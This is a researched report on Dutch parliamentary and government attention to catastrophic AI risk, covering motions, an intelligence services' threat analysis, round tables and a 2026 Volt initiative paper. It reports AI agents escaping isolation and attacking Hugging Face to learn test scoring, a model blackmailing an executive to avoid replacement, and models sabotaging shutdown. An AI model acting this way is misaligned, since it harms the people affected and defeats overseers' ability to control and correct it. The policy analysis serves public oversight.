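Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie, who had signed the motion, had used his time in the meeting to discuss age checks and children's rights. On 14 May Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA, who had chaired the meeting, also signed, and the motion became no. 1160. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) is otherwise identical to the original. The four signatories' parties held 72 of the 150 seats, so the motion needed four more votes for a majority of the full House. Officials later wrote that the cabinet was carrying out the motion, which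 implies that the House adopted it but doesn't show which other parties voted in favour.

### Was the threat analysis the reply?

On 9 December 2024 David van Weel, minister of justice and security in a new cabinet that included both NSC and the VVD, sent the House the analysis on behalf of three ministers. In his covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Van Weel, 2024), he named the authors, summed up their main conclusion and announced that the cabinet would use the findings when it considered changing its national security strategy, but he did not mention the motion.

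Officials had made the link six days earlier, in the note asking him to approve the letter. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota aanbiedingsbrief analyse van het effect van AI op de nationale veiligheid* (2024), the analysis "partly" carries out motion 1151, the motion's number before Kathmann signed it.

By the ministry's own account, the analysis was partly a reply to the motion, but it is less clear that the motion caused it. In the same note, officials gave a different reason for publishing: AI was developing quickly and had become prominent in public debate, and the services wanted to give a broad public more insight. They mentioned the motion only in the explanatory remarks at the end. A large share of the analysis's footnotes refer to news stories and reports from 2023, which suggests that the services had started well before Six Dijkstra tabled the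 motion. This evidence is circumstantial, since the services could have started later and still used old articles, but it is consistent with officials answering the motion through work that was already under way.

The note does not specify what "partly" left undone, but comparing the analysis with the motion gives a good idea. The analysis covers threats but includes no diplomatic strategy and no list of resilience measures that would fit in the Netherlands. Van Weel's letter offered only a possible change to the security strategy.

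Members who read only the letter could not know that the ministry regarded the analysis as an answer to them, or that it considered that answer incomplete. The previous cabinet had been more open about which motion it was answering with the generative AI vision.

### Six interests and no scenarios

The general intelligence and security service (AIVD), its military counterpart (MIVD) and the national coordinator for counter-terrorism and security (NCTV) wrote *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024). The paper goes through six national security interests in turn: territory, physical safety, the economy, the environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order.

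It contains no scenarios of the kind Six Dijkstra had asked for in the meeting, in which one event leads to another and the reader can see where the country would be helpless. It also does not measure how large a threat AI is. The six interests come from the government's method for assessing national risks, which has criteria such as the number of deaths, the financial cost and the damage to the democratic state. According to an annex, the document uses the interests only to describe how AI could be a threat.

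The services covered two of the motion's three examples well: cyberattacks and disinformation. They wrote that AI's influence on cyberattacks was not yet clearly visible, but that attackers could use language models to find targets, write convincing phishing emails and produce malware. Disinformation gets several pages. In July 2024 the AIVD, the MIVD and the police helped disrupt a Russian campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on X. Mass surveillance, the third example, has no section of its own and comes up mostly in remarks about China.

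The analysis also touches on catastrophic misuse. The services thought AI posed no substantial threat to physical safety in the Netherlands at the time. They cited a test by RAND, an American research organisation, which had concluded that the language models of the day could not produce biological weapons. But they also noted that other researchers had used generative AI to develop biologically active proteins that do not exist in nature, and they did not rule out that AI could be used to make such weapons.

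The wording of these judgements varies a lot:

| Term | What the services applied it to |
|---|---|
| Very likely (*zeer waarschijnlijk*) | AI strengthens existing threats to national security |
| Likely (*waarschijnlijk*) | Malicious people will largely determine AI's effect on national security in the coming years |
| Doubtful (*twijfelachtig*) | AI leads to more people radicalising or committing terrorist violence |
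| Not excluded (*niet uitgesloten*) | Someone uses AI models to develop chemical or biological weapons |
| Very small (*zeer gering*) | The chance that AI gaining control over people could at some point affect national security |
| Certainly not (*zeker niet*) | AI means the end of humanity |

None of these terms comes with a number or a range. The glossary defines "deepfake" and "malware" but not "very small", which could mean one in fifty or one in a million, a difference that would matter to a minister deciding whether to spend money on the problem.

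### Why did the services think the chance was very small?

In the paragraph on loss of control, on page 27, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV first concluded that for now (*vooralsnog*) the development of AI that could independently gain control over people was no threat to national security. They then fairly summarised the opposing view of some experts, who fear that AI could take over if people leave more and more important decisions to it, or if AI systems seek to extend their influence. Such systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own, and copy and modify themselves.

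The services gave two reasons for not sharing this fear. The first was that no existing system could do these things, although they did not rule it out entirely and acknowledged recent research in which new models had performed relevant tasks. The second was that the idea remained contested. An earlier chapter gives a third reason. Nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks), and according to the services, most experts agreed it was questionable whether anyone ever would.

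The first reason was sensible in 2024, but it applies only to the systems of that year. The services were assessing whether AI control could affect national security "at some point", and the current limits of models are weak evidence about that. They are even weaker evidence because the same analysis, a few paragraphs earlier, raises the possibility of exponential progress, since people can use generative AI to build new AI.

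The second reason doesn't justify "very small" either. If engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold, the sensible conclusion is that nobody knows, and most people would stay off it. The third reason relies on a claim about most experts, but the footnote for that claim lists the WRR's 2021 report, published a year before ChatGPT, and two articles from the technology news outlets ZDNET and WIRED. That is weak support for a claim about a whole field. An AI also wouldn't need to match people at everything for them to lose control of it. Six Dijkstra's self-adapting malware would only have to be good at spreading and hiding.

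The claim in the introduction that AI will "certainly" not mean the end of humanity comes without an argument. It is also hard to reconcile with page 27, where the services could not entirely rule out AI gaining control over people. They could then be certain of humanity's survival only if they knew that such an AI would keep people alive, and they gave no reason to think it would.

In their defence, the services had to tell the public which dangers mattered most in the next few years. Criminals were already using AI for phishing and Russia was using it for propaganda, but the services had no comparable case of an AI seizing control of anything. They would have had to justify putting the speculative danger first.

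But they ranked the risks by likelihood alone, because they had chosen not to estimate how bad each would be. The Netherlands spends a great deal on dikes against floods that few people now alive will ever see, because a breach would be so destructive. A very small chance of losing control of AI might deserve similar precautions, but readers can't tell from the analysis whether it does.

The services also differed from Six Dijkstra on a more basic point. They started from the premise that AI itself is not a threat, and that the danger lies in how people apply it and what they intend. That premise leaves little room for an AI that does damage nobody wanted. They did allow for accidents, and wrote that careless use could lead to anything from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital processes. They also called it a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming that people do not understand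 how modern language models reach their decisions, but they did not connect these remarks to the paragraph on page 27.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

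Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, challenged the services' judgement in the Senate (Eerste Kamer), the upper house of parliament. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, on 25 September, the senator cited page 27 and asked five cabinet members whether the incidents gave reason to revise that judgement. The senator also asked whether the cabinet members could still assume that malicious people and states are the main source of danger, when agents on a legitimate task choose harmful methods that their developer never intended.

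The incident seriously weakens the premise about intentions, because no spy or criminal was behind the break-in. It is weaker evidence against the "very small" chance, since the agents were looking for information about their test and showed no sign of seeking control over people. The services' forecast that malicious users would matter most in the coming years could also still prove right. But the reassurance about existing systems no longer holds, because hundreds of agents escaping their isolation and attacking a company together is much closer to what the worried experts described than anything the services knew of in 2024.

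Nicolaï also pointed to a possible reason for the blind spot. In the explanatory memorandum to a draft law on the intelligence services, the government acknowledges that the services' security investigations have traditionally focused on "persons and organisations as actors". If that focus explains the paragraph, a new estimate of the probability would not be enough, because someone would also need the power to investigate an AI system with no hostile owner.

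The published judgement was 21 months old by then. Senator Nicolaï treated it as the services' current position and referred to no later version. He asked whether the services had since taken the incidents into account in other analyses and, if they had made no new assessment, whether they now had reason to make one.

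## What did MPs hear from experts, campaigners and citizens?

Since 2023, House committees have invited outsiders to talk about chatbots, the supervision of AI, its economic opportunities and cyber security. None of these sessions was about catastrophic risk. At least three members heard arguments that AI poses an extinction risk at evening events a campaign group organised in Amsterdam. In June 2026, a group of young people asked the cabinet what it would do if AI became smarter than humans, and at what point development should stop. The state secretary answered that no such limit exists.

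### A masterclass and three round tables

The digital affairs committee scheduled a one-hour public briefing on ChatGPT for 19 April 2023, two weeks after the House voted on its four general AI motions. The programme, the Tweede Kamer's *Masterclass ChatGPT* (2023), lists three speakers. Eric Postma, a professor of AI at Tilburg University, was to explain how ChatGPT worked and put it in a wider perspective. Arjan Goudsblom of Techleap was to cover its uses for business, especially start-ups, and José van Dijck, a media professor at Utrecht University, its effects on education and the media. The programme did not list loss of control of AI as a topic for any speaker, though Postma's talk was the natural place to raise it and the Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter only a month earlier.

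The same committee held a round table on 10 October 2024 about explaining the rules for AI and supervising compliance. The employers' organisations VNO-NCW en MKB-Nederland (2024) warned in their position paper that the design of supervision could greatly affect innovation, competitiveness and the protection of rights. Another paper, *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, favours a network of supervisors, each with expertise in its own sector. That arrangement suits a flawed hiring program or medical device, but it's less obvious which sector's supervisor would deal with a general-purpose model that nobody could switch off.

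The economic affairs committee's round table of 26 March 2026 was about opportunities from the start. In *Initiatief rondetafelgesprek / hoorzitting*, Claire Martens-America proposed six questions for it, such as which policies encourage or discourage companies from using AI and what an AI hub could contribute. None of them was about catastrophic risk. She wanted the round table held before a debate on the AI Deltaplan, a November 2025 plan to strengthen the Dutch AI sector.

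Two of the papers for that session differ sharply in tone. KickstartAI (2026), a foundation set up by Ahold Delhaize, ING, KLM and the Dutch railways, described AI as a catalyst for a better and more resilient society, and rejected the idea of a race that someone has to win. Onno Eric Blom, in *Input voor Rondetafelgesprek “Optimaal Benutten van AI-kansen”*, called AI the largest social and economic transition the country had ever gone through in a single cabinet period. Blom, who co-wrote the Deltaplan, worried that the companies and countries that own the technology increasingly decide where wealth arises and what information people see, while Europe hardly plays a part. This fear that the wrong people will control AI differs from the fear that nobody will control it.

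*Samen, slimmer, sterker*, a paper of 13 February 2026 on AI as strategic infrastructure, includes loss of control in a list of risks. Its introduction mentions autonomous systems that are hard to control, after disinformation, cyberattacks and the vulnerability of vital services.

A round table on cyber security followed on 20 May 2026. In written questions that they wanted answered before that date, MPs asked the cabinet, among other things, whether makers of advanced AI should have to disclose more about their security measures, incidents and the risk of misuse (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Better disclosure could help prevent a catastrophe, since someone who steals or misuses a powerful model could do great harm with it. But the questions were about digital security and only touched on existential risk.

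Because catastrophic risk was missing from the programmes, critics who regard it as a distraction from present harms had no occasion to make their case either. Members could not count on the committees to arrange for a worried researcher and a sceptical one to question each other.

### The conference in Belgium

Ingrid Michon-Derkzen of the VVD and Jesse Six Dijkstra of NSC represented the House at a conference on AI for parliamentarians from 24 countries on 28 and 29 January 2024. The Walloon and Brussels parliaments hosted it as part of Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. The delegation's report, the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag Interparlementaire Conferentie (IPC)* (2024), describes four sessions, on culture, education, health care and the public sector.

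Speakers discussed watermarks for AI-made images, teachers who know less about the technology than their pupils, and insurers who might want to see predictions of a patient's life expectancy. The last session covered discriminatory government systems and the unlawful tracing of citizens during the Covid pandemic. Speakers came closest to discussing human control of AI in the session on health care, where they stressed that doctors remain responsible for every diagnosis and may ignore an AI's advice. The report contains nothing about catastrophe or AI systems that people can no longer stop.

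The delegation added a list of AI motions that parliament had recently adopted on the conference's themes. It put Rajkowski's motion on AI's harms to society under the creative sector and understandably left out no. 986, the motion on AI safety research, which fits none of the four themes. Six Dijkstra tabled his motion on losing control of AI less than three months later, but the report contains no evidence that he got the idea in Belgium.

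Three more such meetings followed between December 2025 and April 2026. The first was about carrying out and enforcing the AI Act, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een interparlementaire uitwisseling* (2025). The second, in Cyprus, was about AI's opportunities and challenges, according to the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (2026). The third was the European Parliament's AI Days in Brussels.

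One speaker at the AI Days made a proposal relevant to catastrophic risk. The Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van drie interparlementaire bijeenkomsten over AI (AI-Days)* (2026) reports that Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a member of the European Parliament, wanted an international framework for AI comparable to earlier treaties on strategic and potentially destabilising technologies. His main concern was democratic control as algorithms increasingly influence decisions and public opinion. Gheorghe Piperea, another MEP, warned in the same discussion against too much regulation. The report also uses the words "loss of control" where a Polish politician discusses employees who can never switch off from work.

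| Date | Meeting | House members attending, or known contributors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2023 | Technical briefing, digital affairs committee | Postma, Goudsblom and Van Dijck (speakers) | ChatGPT in business, education and media |
| 28–29 January 2024 | Conference in Belgium | Michon-Derkzen (VVD), Six Dijkstra (NSC) | Culture, education, health care, public sector |
| 10 October 2024 | Round table, digital affairs committee | VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland (position paper) | Explaining AI rules and supervising compliance |
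| 8 December 2025 | Exchange in Brussels | Zwinkels (CDA), Van den Berg (JA21) | The AI Act |
| 14–15 January 2026 | Conference in Nicosia | El Boujdaini (D66), Van Dijk (PVV), Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA), Van den Berg (JA21) | Opportunities and challenges |
| 26 March 2026 | Round table, economic affairs committee | KickstartAI and Blom (position papers) | Making the most of AI |
| 14–15 April 2026 | AI Days in Brussels | El Boujdaini (D66), Zwinkels (CDA), Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA, online), Van den Berg (JA21) | EU institutions, elections, work, the AI Act |
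| 20 May 2026 | Round table | – | Cyber security and information security |

### Two evenings in Amsterdam

The Existential Risk Observatory set out to bring MPs together with authorities on existential risk, which the committees had not done. *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk awareness* describes the group's strategy of putting MPs on a stage with these authorities so that the authorities would influence them. The group had already met several MPs and their assistants, and had a volunteer lobbyist and a freelance publicist.

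Its first debate, in 2023, filled a 320-seat hall at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, gave the main talk by video link. Rajkowski and Van Raan then joined a panel with an AI doctoral student, an interior ministry employee and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute. The panellists received the moderator's questions in advance. The event cost less than €2,000 and took two staff members about four weeks of full-time work.

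The organisers deliberately invited no sceptic, because they thought one might reduce their chance of success and that people could hear the opposing view in plenty of other places. Several visitors complained that the panel mostly agreed. The choice makes sense as a way of winning attention, but it was a poor way to inform the two lawmakers, who heard the argument for extinction risk with nobody there to challenge it.

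Both members proposed a follow-up meeting, and one suggested "what politics should do" as its topic. The organisers did not expect too much of this. They wrote that the members were extremely busy, that AI risk was one of fifty issues for them, and that they probably did not yet understand it thoroughly. The organisers hoped members would use the group's input in questions and motions.

Rajkowski's later record is consistent with that hope. She co-signed Six Dijkstra's motion in April 2024. On 10 June she sent ministers written questions about a letter in which employees called OpenAI reckless and said supervision was lacking. A minister in the next cabinet answered on 9 September. But she had already raised "value alignment" in committee in January 2023, before the debate in Amsterdam, so campaigners need not have prompted her interest.

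Dekker-Abdulaziz was on the programme of a second evening at the same venue. Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement, *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, also lists Brakel; Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture; and Joep Meindertsma, a founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Leahy was to explain why he considers AI an existential risk. The announcement opens by stating as fact that AI "poses existential risks", which is the main point in dispute.

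### Did campaigners get a motion passed?

The announcement introduced Dekker-Abdulaziz as the author of a motion for more AI safety research that the House had accepted unanimously. The vote was unanimous, but the announcement made the motion's request (no. 986) sound firmer than it was.

In a comment on an online forum, Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, went further and credited the group's work with about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers, one in *TIME*, a sold-out debate and "a passed parliamentary motion in the Netherlands". Barten did not name the motion, but it is almost certainly no. 986, which the group had cited in its account of the debate.

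Some evidence supports the claim. Before the first Amsterdam evening, the group had published opinion pieces recommending extra AI safety research as an easy step for the Dutch government, and it had been talking to MPs and their assistants. Campaigners also use the motion's English terms, "AI alignment" and "AI safety research".

The official record does not support the group's claim to have produced the motion. In the motion, Dekker-Abdulaziz credited the warning about alignment to the WRR, and she gave no other source when she read it out. Rajkowski had also already introduced the term to the committee. And a campaigner worried about extinction would probably have defined alignment differently. The group may have helped to spread the idea, but its own word is the only evidence that it produced the motion.

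By November 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory wanted much stronger measures. *AI Policy Proposals* (2023) includes a pause, licences for AI developers, compulsory model tests, external audits and the tracking of advanced AI hardware. None of the four motions of April 2023 had asked for any of these. After the Bletchley summit, the group also held drinks to discuss Dutch AI policy. The invitation mentions academics and policymakers but no members of the House.

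PauseAI protested in The Hague. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) announced an hour-long protest there for 11 August 2023. The organisation later reported speeches, flyers and a call on the government to prioritise AI risk. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* also listed The Hague as a location for an international protest on 21 October. These accounts come from the movement itself and mention no meeting with an MP.

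The Future of Life Institute's pause letter reached the House in a footnote to the cabinet's answers to written questions (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The cabinet acknowledged that the speed of AI's development brought uncertainty. It cited the WRR's view that nobody can predict how new AI will affect public values, and concluded that society needed a continuous debate and that the government should learn as it went. It then pointed to the vision on generative AI it was writing.

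### What if AI becomes smarter than people?

Each year the House's committee on public expenditure invites young people to the V-100, where they question the government about its spending. Participants are between 18 and 29, according to the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering's *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en impact toekomstige generaties* (2026). One group's topic in 2026 was the effect of AI on future generations. In *Talking about AI in the Dutch parliament*, Heijman, a participant, called the topic very important and overlooked in parliament.

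The committee sent the group's nine questions to the cabinet on 4 June. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty, replied on 16 June. Officials had wanted the answers ready for a meeting of the digital affairs committee two days later.

The first question was what the government would do if AI became smarter than humans, and at what limit "we" would stop its development or regulate it further. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, Aerdts (2026) first described the change as a gradual process rather than a single event. AI would get better at more and more tasks, and would outperform many people at more of them. Because nobody could foresee exactly how this would change work, education and the economy, the cabinet was not preparing for one particular scenario. It would follow developments closely and decide what to do based on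 the effects that emerged.

She said, "There is no limit at which AI development is banned." The AI Act bans some AI systems because their risk is unacceptable, but these bans do not set a point at which development has to stop. The Act also has extra rules for general-purpose models, the type behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model counts as "high impact" if it meets certain criteria, including the amount of computing power used to train it. Its maker must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. Lawmakers can adjust the risk categories later.

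Aerdts's answer included no limit for stopping. She did give a computing power threshold for further regulation, which is a fair reply to that half of the question, though computing power measures what went into a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do. She did not say what should happen if a maker found a risk it could not reduce. She described the current law without saying whether the cabinet thought there should be a limit.

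Her caution is partly justified. It is hard to measure when AI becomes "smarter than humans", since it can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, and a line drawn too early could be in the wrong place. But a government can make a conditional plan without predicting the future, just as a hospital can decide what it will do when its intensive care unit is full without knowing which disease will fill it. Waiting for effects works for problems that grow slowly and can be put right, such as a skills shortage. If people lost control of a very capable system, it might be too late to act by the time the cabinet saw the effects.

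Officials had told Aerdts that the answers mainly cited the cabinet's broad AI policy. Their summary of the questions mentioned regulation, social security and public understanding of AI, but not the possibility of AI surpassing humans. The answers also follow much the same reasoning as the 2023 reply that cited the pause letter: the future is uncertain, so the government will watch and learn.

The second question was about sharing AI's costs and benefits and protecting social security. Aerdts was more willing to predict here, saying that, based on earlier automation, the cabinet did not expect a structural rise in unemployment. It thought higher productivity could leave more money for social provisions, and it would spend €100 million a year on lifelong learning from 2028. This prediction is hard to reconcile with her first answer. Earlier automation left people plenty of other work to do,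 so it is a less reliable guide if AI outperforms people at more and more tasks.

The young people also asked whether dependence on American AI companies affected the government's willingness or ability to regulate. Aerdts replied that it was not an obstacle and cited the AI Act as proof. The Act proves that the EU could pass such a law, but it is little evidence of whether governments would enforce it against a company whose models their economies relied on.

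Heijman especially welcomed the fourth question, on whether anyone had studied AI's effects on learning at every level of education. Aerdts knew of no such overall study, though two programmes were covering parts of the subject. Asked how the government would make AI developments understandable to citizens, she listed courses, library programmes and the public register of government algorithms, and promised the House more information on digital skills policy in early 2027.

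In answer to three questions about the AI Deltaplan, Aerdts said she knew the plan and her ministry was in contact with the Delta Instituut, which was carrying it out. The institute was working on a European research centre and on an AI impact and safety institute that would inform politicians about AI's effects on society. The cabinet had reserved no money in the national budget for the plan.

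## What did Volt propose in 2026, and what did the cabinet accept?

In June 2026 Volt leader Laurens Dassen published an initiative paper with 17 proposals on AI, including a worldwide treaty against the spread of dangerous systems. In written answers to him on 30 June, the cabinet accepted none of the 17 as new policy and refused an urgent European AI summit. It did not comment on the treaty, verification built into AI chips or criminal liability, because Dassen had not asked about them. In November he tabled a motion on who is liable when AI models cause damage.

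### Seventeen proposals

Dassen published *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* on 18 June and presented it to the House a week later with a one-sentence covering letter, *Geleidende brief* (2026). In the paper, he complained that politicians were treating one of the most far-reaching technologies in history as just another promising innovation.

Most of his proposals deal with jobs, money and dependence on American companies. He wants a tax on firms that replace staff with AI, for instance, and a joint seat for government and citizens on the boards of the largest technology companies. Four proposals bear on catastrophe, though the last does so only loosely:

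1. The cabinet should work for a worldwide AI coalition, with a ban on AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity and a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons.
2. It should get investors and scientists talking with companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, about a way to verify how and where people use AI chips.
3. It should bring the worst breaches of AI rules under criminal law, so that prosecutors can pursue individuals.
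4. It should meet other European leaders at an urgent AI summit that same summer.

A fifth proposal, which relates to existential risk, would require AI companies active in the Netherlands to have insurance. Dassen took the idea from aviation, nuclear energy and offshore drilling, where companies need safety certificates and inspections before anyone will insure them against a disaster.

Dassen's paper lists costs of about €600 million for a large European computing centre in Rotterdam, €1 million for an advisory council and €100 billion for a European AI industry. It gives no estimate for the treaty, the chip research or the extra prosecutors, and Dassen admitted that the list was incomplete.

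### Would an AI let people switch it off?

Dassen based his case on a test by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. By his account, Claude was organising a chief executive's mailbox when it found emails about the man's affair with his secretary and about a plan to replace Claude with another system. It then threatened to reveal the affair if he switched it off. In Dassen's view, Claude was pursuing its assignment, without any malfunction, and had acquired an aim that nobody gave it, self-preservation. He called this loss of control and asked what would happen if people tried to switch off an AI that ran the power grid, the financial markets or the armed forces.

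The test is evidence that a model can choose blackmail without being told to. But Anthropic invented the company and the affair, and designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The threat also did not make the model impossible to switch off, since the executive could still have done so and accepted that his wife might learn of the affair.

A few pages later, Dassen cited better evidence, a 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish in which eight of thirteen models tried to sabotage their own shutdown. He didn't report how often each model did so, and a model that resists once in a thousand runs is a different problem from one that resists nearly every time. But his point was that an operator who relies on an emergency switch would worry about either.

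To explain why an AI would resist being turned off, Dassen imagined one that counts potatoes in a factory. It reasons that it must exist in order to count, so staying switched on becomes a matter of life and death, and it will do anything to avoid being turned off. It is a standard argument in AI safety that almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep running, but it does not follow that the system will do anything to avoid shutdown. The potato counter would have to plan ahead, recognise a shutdown as an obstacle, and give counting priority over an instruction to stop. Developers try to train models to put the instruction first. The real dispute is whether that training holds up in very capable systems, which Dassen's example does not settle.

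Two other steps in Dassen's argument are weak. He wrote that people cannot see what happens inside modern AI partly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Neural networks were already opaque before that, because training spreads their behaviour over billions of numbers that no person wrote. He also stated, without giving a source, that more advanced models are more likely to deceive, blackmail or manipulate researchers.

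The paper is also unclear about who or what is dangerous. The section on control begins with the claim that the greatest risk of AI is that people *can* make it do what they want. The rest of the paragraph is about models that deceive their makers, so a "not" is probably missing. But elsewhere Dassen wrote that the technology is not necessarily the enemy, and that the people behind it do the harm. The intelligence services started from much the same premise in 2024 and concluded that loss of control was very unlikely to matter. If Dassen agrees with them, the remedy is to take power away from a few American executives. That would not help if he fears the systems themselves, because a European company with public representatives on its board could lose control of one just as easily.

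He came closest to discussing existential risk when he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could mean the end of humanity, and when he warned, in the proposal for a coalition, of permanent damage to humanity "as we know it".

### How did Dassen count the AI motions?

Dassen used a count of motions to show that the House was not paying attention. The figures go up to 15 May 2026:

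| Type of motion | No change to the rules | Change to the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about opportunities | 33 | 7, asking for deregulation | 40 |
| Expressing concern | 21 | 8, asking for regulation | 29 |

Motions of the first type usually called for more AI in schools, hospitals and government. Dassen added that the first AI motion dated from 2022, when members tabled three out of a record 5,010 motions, and that the average in recent years was around 25. He compared this with 916 motions on asylum in the same period.

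His data come from Parlis, the House's document system, through the House's information desk. He did not publish the search terms, the list of motions or the rules for sorting them, so nobody can repeat the count from the paper. The search terms could affect the count a lot. Most of the motions from 28 March 2023, for example, concerned government algorithms, and a search for *kunstmatige intelligentie* would miss any that did not use the term.

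The claim about 2022 is also unconfirmed, because Dassen did not name the three motions from that year. The claim is a little surprising, since the government had been working on AI policy since 2018 and members normally table motions on subjects that large. A narrow search could explain it.

The numbers don't quite fit together either. The table adds up to 69 motions. Without the three from 2022, that leaves 66 over a little under three and a half years, or about twenty a year. An average of 25 a year would give nearly ninety in all. The average may be too high, in which case the House paid even less attention than Dassen said. Or he may have left out about twenty motions that were neither hopeful nor worried, in which case the forty about opportunities were not the majority he called them.

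The count is of little use for catastrophic risk, because "concern" covers everything from biased software to autonomous weapons. Six Dijkstra's motion on losing control of AI would count the same as a motion about deepfakes. It is also unclear how Dassen would classify a motion like no. 1003, which asked for a vision of both the potential and the risks. His broader point still holds, because even if the search missed half of the AI motions, there would have been several times as many about asylum.

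### A treaty led by countries outside the race

The coalition is the most ambitious of the proposals. Dassen would begin with medium-sized countries, because they are not competing to build the most powerful AI, and later use their cooperation to bring in the United States and China. Members would close their markets to any technology the coalition banned. The eventual goal is a non-proliferation treaty with international supervision.

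His reason for going worldwide is sound. If one country restricts a dangerous kind of AI, developers can move to a country that doesn't, which gives every government a motive to be lenient. His reason for starting with medium-sized countries is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. He also wants Europe to build its own AI industry to compete with American systems, so a Netherlands that followed all 17 proposals would be joining the AI race while leading the countries that stay out of it.

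Closing the EU market, which has about 450 million consumers, could put considerable pressure on a company that wants to sell there. But people could lose control of a system before anyone sells it. Dassen's own example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic first gave only to selected firms because of its hacking ability. A sales ban would not have affected the copy in Anthropic's data centre.

The nuclear comparison is more problematic. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament, while the other members promise never to acquire any. An AI treaty on that model would recognise America and China as the lawful owners of the most dangerous systems and bar Europe from having them. Dassen seems to want something closer to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which ban those weapons for everyone.

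Inspectors would also have a harder job than they do with uranium, because anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them. In Aerdts (2026), *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, state secretary Willemijn Aerdts answered Dassen's questions about Mythos and wrote that freely available models were getting closer to the abilities of the most advanced ones. She was discussing cyber security, but if she is right, a treaty would have to restrict the publication of models as well as their sale.

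Dassen also proposes a ban, which he describes in two ways. In his list of decisions for the House, he wants to ban AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity. In his explanation of the coalition, he says countries should establish when the risk of developing or using AI is too great. Neither version gives a concrete criterion, such as an amount of computing power or a list of prohibited capabilities. Human dignity is also the wrong test if the worry is catastrophe. A program that scores citizens for good behaviour seriously violates human dignity but threatens no one's survival, while a model that designs viruses might not seem to violate it until someone used it.

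Dassen went further in the chapter on the economy, writing that governments should hold back AI development when policy cannot keep pace with research. This is close to the pause campaigners asked for in 2023. Dassen's idea is not among the paper's 17 proposals, so the House cannot decide on it by voting on them.

### What could ASML do?

Countries will limit their own AI only if they can check that others are doing the same, and Dassen wanted the Netherlands to make that checking possible. He described a layered system in which a register would record where advanced AI chips are and who controls them, and export rules would block buyers who refuse to be checked. Sensors and network monitors at data centres, or security features inside the chips, could then detect whether someone was using a large cluster for undeclared work. He compared this to inspecting nuclear plants.

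The Netherlands matters here because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Dassen wrote that no advanced AI chip can exist without them. That is slightly too strong, since Chinese manufacturers have made usable AI chips with older machines, but the best chips depend on ASML.

ASML, however, does not design or make chips. A company such as Nvidia would have to design a security feature, and a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan would have to build it into the chips. ASML could help by insisting on the feature and being prepared to refuse machines to customers who won't cooperate. The Dutch government would have to back such a refusal, but *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was lobbying in Washington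 against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. In December the House also decided to write to its counterparts in Washington, which parliaments rarely do, to ask them not to impose export restrictions on companies like ASML, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026).

So both the cabinet and the House have been protecting ASML's freedom to sell. They could still agree to conditions that applied equally to every buyer. On the same trip, Sjoerdsma signed Pax Silica, a US-led pact to coordinate the supply of chips and AI, which might be a place to discuss such conditions. But China, one of the two countries the treaty most needs, is unlikely to accept a register that came out of an American alliance.

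Dassen asked only for a research programme agreed with ASML, a modest and sensible first step. He also promised access to a market of several hundred billion euros, without giving a source for the figure. Even perfect verification would address only part of the problem, because it would show inspectors only where the chips are and roughly how heavily they are used. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in the company's own test, and a chip register would have shown nothing unusual about where they ran.

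### Criminal liability, and a gap in the AI Act demands

Companies that break the AI Act can receive administrative fines. Dassen argued that large technology companies simply budget for them. He cited Kathrin Gardhouse and Patrick Birken of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, on using criminal law to enforce the Act. He proposed adding the most serious violations to the Economic Offences Act (*Wet op de economische delicten*). Prosecutors could then use Article 51 of the Criminal Code to pursue both the company and the people who ordered or directed the offence. He also wanted more money for the prosecution service.

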